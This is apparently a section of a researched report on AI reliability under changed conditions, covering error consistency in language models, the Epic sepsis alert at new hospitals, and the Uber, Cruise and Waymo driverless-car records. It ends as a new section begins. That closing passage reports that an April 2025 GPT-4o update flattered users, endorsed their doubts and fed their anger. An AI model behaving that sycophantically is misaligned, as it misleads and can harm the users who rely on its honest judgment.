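$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

Suppose success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and an agent succeeds on a task with probability $p$. Under squared error, its bias² is $(1-p)^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks has an error-incoherence of 0, because all its errors are consistent. The agent with a 60% chance on every task has an error-incoherence of 0.6. If its chance rose to 90% on every task, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9, even though it would fail much less often. A higher value therefore means that a larger share of the remaining failures is random, and a model with a higher value can still be more reliable.

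To see how model size affected the two parts, the researchers tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They used at least 30 attempts per question and varied the worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the questions by how long the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty.

Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the random share of errors stayed the same or grew with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy. Larger size reduced both kinds of error on hard questions, but it reduced the consistent kind faster.

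A simpler experiment, with more control over training, gave a similar result. In it, transformers of several sizes learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew. The larger models learned where the lowest point was sooner than they learned to follow a long path there without drifting. This task is far simpler than an agent's work, so the experiment illustrates how size could affect agents but doesn't measure how large the effect is.

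Hägele and colleagues compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same multiple-choice science questions and programming tasks. Accuracy was similar, but a larger share of the error in the longer attempts was random. Telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy, and it slightly reduced the random share for every model tested except Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The increase in random share therefore seems to come from attempts that happen to run long, not from a larger allowance for reasoning.

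Combining several attempts at a task can reduce an agent's random errors, but not its consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini on each science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias didn't change.

Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can raise accuracy when an agent's errors vary between attempts. If an agent has a 60% chance of answering any yes-or-no question correctly on each attempt, the majority answer is right 68% of the time with 5 attempts and 85% of the time with 25. An agent that always fails the same 40% of questions stays at 60%, and voting makes results worse on questions where an agent is usually wrong.

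This procedure leaves the model's parameters fixed, so the gain comes entirely from how people run the model. But it suits questions better than actions because, as Hägele and colleagues point out, an agent working in the world usually can't return to the starting point for another attempt. Benchmark software can restore a customer's records after each refund and let the agent try again, but once a company has paid a refund, it can't average that refund with 24 other attempts.

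## A hospital sepsis alert at new sites

The Epic Sepsis Model is far simpler than an AI agent. It uses a patient's records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hospitals can have it alert staff when the score is high. The original version used the same formula everywhere, so if two hospitals test it in the same way and get different results, the difference must come from the hospitals and their patients.

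### How the alert reached hospitals

Sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses. Epic Systems sells health-record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems use, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic built a sepsis prediction model from the records of about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and released it to customers in 2018.

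The method was penalised logistic regression, which estimates risk as

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

Each $x$ is an item from the record, such as a temperature, a laboratory result, an existing illness or a drug. The weights $b$ come from the training data, and the penalty keeps them small so that the model doesn't fit chance patterns. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes.

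Hundreds of hospitals had the model before outsiders knew how well it worked. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021) pointed out that Epic had published no validation study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic responded to complaints about secrecy by saying that its customers could see the formula and accuracy figures on a website for users. So hospitals that had bought the software could check it, but other researchers mostly couldn't.

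### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the scores at the University of Michigan's hospital. This was an external validation, a test at a site that took no part in building the model. It covered 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but at Michigan it was 0.63.

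The alert went off at a score of 6 or more. The counts below follow from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 12% |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 5% |

Just under 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis. The chance of sepsis was 12% when the model raised an alert and still 5% when it didn't. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

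Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case of sepsis if they checked each patient only at the first alert. If they responded to every alert and looked for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to examine 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Staff already knew about most of the 843 cases the alert flagged. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, so the alert flagged about 38 hospital stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up.

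Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

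The point about the 183 patients is fair, provided that staff still read the alerts after so many false ones. The objection to the threshold is weaker, because Michigan's operations committee had chosen 6, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases than the two-thirds missed at 6. The AUROC covers every possible threshold, so choosing a different one wouldn't change the value of 0.63.

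### What the two accuracy figures measured

Epic and the Michigan researchers measured different things, so the drop from 0.83 to 0.63 isn't simply the loss from moving to a new hospital. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but rested on a definition he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

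*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and changed only which scores it counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
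| Also before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient. The model used antibiotics as an input, and doctors often prescribe them because they already suspect infection. Like the kidney model that picked up on the timing of blood tests, it had partly learned to detect what the staff already suspected.

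That explains only part of the drop, because a score from early in a stay also has less data behind it. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 over the same step, so the harder task may account for as much as 0.09 of that.

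In the first row of the table, where the scoring is generous, the model did better at Michigan than Epic's published range, which counts against blaming the new site. Epic's method differed from Kamran's, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a good part of the well-known drop probably comes from a stricter test. Training a larger model on the same billing codes and inputs would have rewarded it just as much for learning clinicians' suspicions, and it might have learned them better.

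Changing the definition of sepsis alone also changes the model's measured performance. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared one set of scores from a newer version of the model, for the same patients, against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under a research definition known as Sepsis-3, and 0.94 under one based on Medicare's quality measure.

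### The same formula at other hospitals

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for published AUROCs of the original model. Much of that range again reflects differences in method. The 0.47 is the Michigan value from before treatment, and a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues got 0.83 using diagnosis codes.

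Comparisons that apply one method to several hospitals are more useful. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes one such study, which covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, multiple illnesses, or cancer was more common. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in people who are already very sick.

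The clearest comparison is in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which calculated the original model's scores at four American health systems, using the Sepsis-3 definition at all of them. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The model's size and training were the same at every site, so they can't explain the difference.

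Some of the gap may exist because some patients were easier to rank than others, though. Dutta and colleagues' overall AUROC of 0.89 fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits in their study were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and ranking those patients below the seriously ill raises a model's AUROC. A hospital with many such visits can therefore report a high AUROC even if the alert is mediocre on its wards.

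The alert's measured accuracy also depends on the time window used. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. The alert appeared in 41% of the visits with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees instead of the regression formula, trains on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital train it further on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at the four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for the original and from 0.82 to 0.92 for the second version. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original had sepsis,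 compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the second version.

The table gives the new version's results by site.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

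The thresholds are good evidence that each site should set its own. If Michigan had copied Emory's cutoff of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, probably far fewer. The threshold had to differ between sites even though each site had already tuned the model to its own patients.

MetroHealth had the best ranking but not the most trustworthy alerts, because sepsis was rare there. If $\pi$ is the share of patients with sepsis, the share of flagged patients who have it is

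$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\times\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

When $\pi$ is small, false alarms can far outnumber true alerts because most patients don't have sepsis. Under label shift, the probability that an alert is correct therefore differs between hospitals, even if the model ranks patients equally well at each.

The last row of the table concerns record-keeping. The new version is unreliable in the first hour unless the laboratory has returned a blood count, and some hospitals return blood counts faster than others. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model could score them reliably. If Michigan's 60% applies only to the remaining cases, the alert caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

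It is hard to say which change made the second version better, because Epic changed the algorithm, the definition of sepsis and the tuning together, and no site ran the new version untuned. The comparison also slightly favours the new version, because the test used the definition it was trained on. The new version was live during the study, so its alerts could have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis. Sepsis rates stayed at their historical level, which suggests that this effect was small.

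Still, the new version scored 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's internal tests and about the same or better at outside hospitals. Dutta and colleagues found a similar match after training the model on about 250,000 encounters from their own system, Mass General Brigham, and they think local training may explain it. That is plausible, and it would mean that training on the right hospital's data mattered more here than a stronger general model. Comparing the same boosted trees trained with and without local records would show whether they are right.

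The new version still depends on clinicians' suspicions, but less than the old one did. Dutta and colleagues found no loss in performance when they counted only scores from before staff ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But the Sepsis-3 figure fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test for suspected sepsis. In Kamran's data, that test was the most common first sign that staff had a treatment plan.

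False alarms also remain a problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues calculate that staff would need to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. The Tufts preprint reports an AUROC for the new version of 0.86 when each patient counts once, by their highest score, but 0.62 when every score counts. The second measure matches the situation of a nurse who receives an alert.

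### A different alert and a different routine

TREWS, a sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, has a much better reputation. Its developers trained it on five years of records from three hospitals. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS screened 469,419 encounters at two academic and three community hospitals over two years and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and 38% of those evaluated were confirmed as sepsis. The system's sensitivity was 82%.

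These figures look far better than those from Michigan, but they don't show which model is better. The original Epic model's sensitivity ranged from 20% to 79% depending on which scores Kamran and colleagues counted. TREWS also waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, a change its developers made after feedback from clinicians. Waiting should reduce false alarms but delay warnings.

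Adams and colleagues reported the patients' outcomes in Nature Medicine in 2022. The main result, from more than 590,000 encounters, was that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. The review credits the alert with reducing deaths, but the study's design doesn't support that. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* classes the study as a prospective cohort, so nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or a slow response.

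Clinicians decided which alerts to answer quickly, and they may have been quickest with patients whose sepsis was straightforward. A ward with enough nurses probably answers alerts sooner and also gives better care in general. Both would make fast responses look more effective than they were. The bias could run the other way if staff hurried to the sickest patients, who were more likely to die anyway. Statistical adjustment can correct only for recorded differences. Even if fast responses did save lives, the comparison can't show how patients would have done without an alert, because all of them had one.

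In a randomised trial in Thailand, described in the same review of early warning systems, 68% of sepsis patients in the group with a machine learning alert received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% with standard care. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of emergency-department alerts of all kinds and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used them. Since the alerts varied in design, the routine that follows an alert may matter as much as the model behind it. However, hospitals often improve other parts of their sepsis care when they install an alert, which could also explain some of the difference in deaths.

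In use, the clearest difference between the Epic model and TREWS is how often staff respond to alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, while clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts. The article attributes much of TREWS's higher rate to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems also differ in training data, target, setting and institutional support. A low response rate may also result from poor accuracy, since people learn to ignore an alarm that is usually false.

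The evidence that workflow affects how well the alerts work is suggestive at best, because neither the Epic studies nor the TREWS study compared two response routines using the same model in otherwise similar wards. The evidence that the model matters is firmer. The original Epic score ranked patients at Michigan so poorly before treatment that no response routine could have used it to give much early warning.

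### Local validation and monitoring

Validation helps a hospital decide whether to use a model, where to set the threshold and whether to retrain, although it doesn't improve the model itself. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting the revised model test it on local patients, suppress repeat alerts, and have someone such as a bedside nurse check the patient before treatment starts. In 2021, Habib and colleagues had asked health systems to employ data scientists who could do such tests. Singh also wanted more regulatory oversight.

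The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, strongly recommends screening hospital patients for sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues say this recommendation led hospitals to adopt automated tools widely. Citing a 2025 survey by Nong and colleagues, they add that health systems commonly introduce these tools without validating them internally.

Mass General Brigham introduced the alert carefully. Its staff trained the revised model on local records, then ran it silently for almost six months, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. They calculated its accuracy each week and found no decline. In a silent trial, the alert can't influence the diagnoses used to judge it.

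Monitoring gets harder once the alert is live, because doctors act on it. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the success is recorded as a false alarm. A false alarm may also become a recorded case when a cautious doctor responds by ordering cultures and antibiotics for someone with a mild illness. Wong, Currey and colleagues describe this as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution. Silent testing wasn't possible at their four sites because staff already depended on sepsis alerts.

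Organisations have been slow to replace the original model, even though replacing a weak model is easier than monitoring a good one. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

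## Driverless cars and the organisations that run them

A company that runs driverless cars has much more control over the conditions its system operates in than a hospital that buys a sepsis alert, which can't choose its patients. The company decides which streets the cars use, how fast they go and in what weather, and it can change the software in every car. If process can make up for a model's weaknesses, the effect should be visible here. Three American operators, Uber, Cruise and Waymo, have very different records.

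### How Uber's test car failed to recognise a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

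The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, which left ample room to stop. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It used an object's category and recent movement to predict its path, and whenever the category changed, it discarded the record of movement.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
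| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also designed the system without considering pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

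Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators to watch for them. So the shift was between the conditions the designers had assumed and those the cars met in ordinary use, and the company already knew about it.

### The emergency functions Uber had disabled

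The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Braking could no longer do so, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

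The one-second wait was probably not the main problem. Uber had limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds just to reach its permitted maximum. If it had started braking at once, it would have lost only about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 5\times 1.2^2 = 3.6\ \text{m/s}$$

or 8 mph, and would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. By then the software had already wasted more than four seconds.

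The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and there was no way to settle which command the brakes should follow if the two conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system active. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Still, it suggests that the factory-fitted capability Uber had chosen to run the car without would probably have prevented the death.

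### The person who was supposed to intervene

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. It also found that the pedestrian's drug use may have affected her judgment.

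The NTSB's list of contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash.

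Automation complacency also complicates the case for capability, because a better driving system can weaken the human check on it. When a car makes fewer mistakes, its supervisor has fewer reasons to watch. This operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode.

When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had put two people back in each car and added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away. The software now kept its record of an object's movement when it reclassified the object, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and no longer delayed braking. Volvo's safety features stayed on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, a revised version of the software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. This shows that the repair works on the crash that prompted it, but it is weak evidence about how the software would handle the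 next unfamiliar situation, since KataGo also learned to beat the attacks it had trained on and then lost to variations of them.

### Cruise's car after its first impact

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless cars in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

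Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the technical causes and found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged both its own position and which part of it had hit her (Carrier Management, 2024). Fortune (2024) adds that the car had labelled the event a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

Pulling over after a minor side collision is usually sensible because it clears the lane, but here it was dangerous because a person was under the car. Better perception or a more cautious rule might have prevented the mistake. For example, the car could stay still after any collision until a person has checked the scene, although cars would then block traffic after every scrape. Cruise had remote staff who could assist its cars, but according to Fortune, the internal investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw that evening.

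### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how Cruise had dealt with officials. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024).

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's representatives met several regulators and city officials that day, but generally didn't mention the dragging in their first briefings. They planned to play a 45-second video and let officials ask about what they saw. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting press reports that blamed their car for the initial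 collision. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars.

Welch's *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (2024) reports that the law firm also described Cruise's approach to regulators as adversarial. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

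Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it was reviewing and didn't interview any regulators. It couldn't determine which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report doesn't cover GM's internal discussions. The firm also left it to people with engineering expertise to assess the safety of the cars and Cruise's safety processes. Its report is therefore good evidence about disclosure but provides almost no evidence about why the car failed.

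The meetings came after the crash, so they can't have caused it, but they could have affected what happened next. A regulator who doesn't know that a car dragged someone has no reason to ask whether other cars in the fleet would do the same.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now carries passengers in driverless cars. It publishes its crash rates, which covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The table shows the rate per million miles of crashes in which anyone involved reported an injury, regardless of who was at fault.

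| Area | Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate | Human drivers' rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent than with human drivers. The published figures imply 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected if humans had driven the same distance.

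The data on Waymo's crashes come from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. The human crash rates come from police records for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates by where its cars drive, since some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. Its researchers used the same approach on 56.7 million miles of driving in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025).

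People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, its advantage would still be about 74%. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. However, the age of the car doesn't seem to explain much of the advantage. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than human drivers in recent models.

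Other gaps in the comparison are harder to close. It doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. The figures also count only crashes, so they would leave out a car that illegally passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the main result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people normally report to the police. The rate of these police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. They include crashes that only damaged property, which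 may be why San Francisco looks so much worse here than in Waymo's own table. IIHS researchers also had to judge from each report whether an ordinary driver would have called the police.

In Waymo's table, the company's own rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its highest rate is only about 1.7 times its lowest, while human drivers' rates differ more than threefold. Waymo has driven least in Austin and Atlanta, yet its rate in Austin is the lowest of all and its rate in Atlanta is slightly below that in Los Angeles. This suggests that the system's performance carried over to new cities fairly well. But Waymo chose those cities, and Quartz (2026) notes that its cars use only urban roads that have already been mapped. Differences in how often people in each city report crashes may also explain part of the variation in the human rates.

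### Restricting where the cars drive

A system's operational design domain, or operating area for short, is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, including place, speed and weather. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on mapped routes, and the company kept them off highways, below 45 mph and out of heavy rain and snow.

A simple formula shows what such limits do. If $P(c)$ is the share of driving done in condition $c$ and $r(c)$ is the crash rate in that condition, the overall crash rate is

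$$R=\sum_c P(c)\,r(c)$$

Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on clear roads and 10 on snow, and does 5% of its driving on snow. Its overall rate is 0.975. If the company keeps it indoors when it snows, the rate falls by almost half, to 0.5, although the car is as bad on snow as before. Better training would instead lower its crash rate on snow. Both changes improve the published rate, but only better training makes the model more robust, and an outsider who sees only the published rate can't tell which change happened.

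Restricting the operating area is a reasonable way to keep people safe. For someone crossing the street, a car that stays in the garage during a snowstorm is as safe as one that has learned to drive in it. The same reasoning supports Dietterich's view that police shouldn't use face recognition where nobody can check its alarms. But the difference between avoiding snow and being able to drive in it matters when the company expands, because a good record on clear roads provides no evidence about snow.

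A company also can't exclude every unfamiliar situation. Uber's crash happened on an approved route, in approved weather and within the company's own speed limit. No map could have kept the Cruise car away from a woman whom another vehicle threw in front of it. Restrictions work for conditions that somebody can recognise in advance, such as a freeway or a snowfall, but much less well for what other people do.

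Limiting speed is a partial exception, because it reduces the damage from surprises of any kind. Once its brakes are fully applied, a car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ stops in a distance of $v^2/2a$. At Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², that is about 29 metres from 45 mph and 9 metres from 25 mph. Uber set 25 mph as the maximum speed when it resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

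### Expansion, safety cases and updates

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, then began limited operation in Austin in 2024. Staged expansion works like external validation of a hospital model, except that the company can stop after a bad result before many people are exposed. It is less informative if the software changes between stages, because the record from the earlier city then partly describes a different system.

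Before releasing new software, Waymo tests it against criteria for acceptable risk. A safety case sets out the argument for releasing a system. It describes the system, the hazards it may meet, and the tests and their results, and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. Researchers have proposed similar documents for training AI models. A safety case can omit a hazard that nobody thought of. But Uber's staff already knew that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so writing a safety case might have forced someone to ask what the software would do when it encountered someone doing so.

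At the time of the NTSB's report, NHTSA invited companies to submit safety assessments but didn't require or approve them. Arizona had no safety-focused application process for tests like Uber's. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments, and that Arizona have experts examine a company's plans before granting a permit.

After release, a company and its regulators depend on incident reports to find what the tests missed. NHTSA has required crash reports for automated driving systems since 2021, mainly to track defects and enforce recalls. A recall requires the maker to correct a safety defect in vehicles already on the road, and for driverless cars the correction may be a software update. Cruise had to issue a recall after the San Francisco crash.

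Updates matter so much because the cars in a fleet share their software. All of Uber's Volvos used the same system as the car in Tempe, so they all had the same flaw. When one human driver learns from an accident, other drivers mostly don't. A company can give every car the same repair, though a faulty update can spread just as widely. Good incident reporting is therefore more useful for driverless cars than for human drivers, provided the company tests the repair on more than the incident that revealed the problem.

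### What a comparison of the three can support

This comparison can't establish that Waymo has the best record because it has the best process. The companies used different technology and drove in different places. They were also at different stages, since Uber was testing an unfinished system with a human supervisor in 2018, Cruise was running cars without drivers in 2023, and most of Waymo's miles came later. The evidence about Uber and Cruise concerns one notorious crash each, while the evidence about Waymo is an average over hundreds of millions of miles.

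Crash rates for all three would help, but companies don't have to report their mileage. IIHS judged that 50 of Cruise's crashes and 89 of Waymo's between 2021 and 2024, including some with a human supervisor, were serious enough for a police report. Only Waymo had published its driverless miles, so these counts don't show which company crashed more often per mile.

The Tempe crash gives better evidence about process, because the NTSB considered how changing one factor would have affected the outcome. Even with the same driving software, either an attentive operator or Volvo's emergency braking would probably have prevented the death or softened the impact. These findings come close to isolating the effect of process, although they rest on reconstruction and simulation rather than observed results.

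But the software could also have prevented the crash by itself, as Uber's revised version did in simulation. Even the original might have predicted the woman's path if it had consistently recognised her as a pedestrian, because it could sometimes project a crossing from a pedestrian's speed. We can't tell from the crash whether consistent recognition would have required a larger model, more suitable training data or just a different rule for handling changes of category. Any one of several changes would probably have been enough to prevent the crash, so the failure can't be meaningfully divided between process and the model.

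Waymo could provide a better test with data it already has. Its published figures combine all its software versions, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for firm conclusions. As the mileage grows, it could compare successive versions on the same streets, which would show how much the driving system itself has improved. Comparing one version in established and newly opened areas would show how much reliability it loses when conditions change.

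## Failures traced to testing and release practice at AI laboratories

AI laboratories could run the comparison that Waymo has yet to publish by keeping a model's parameters fixed and changing how they test, release or operate it. They rarely do this on purpose, but several failures since 2025 came close to it by accident. Nearly all the evidence about these failures comes from the companies themselves.

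### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

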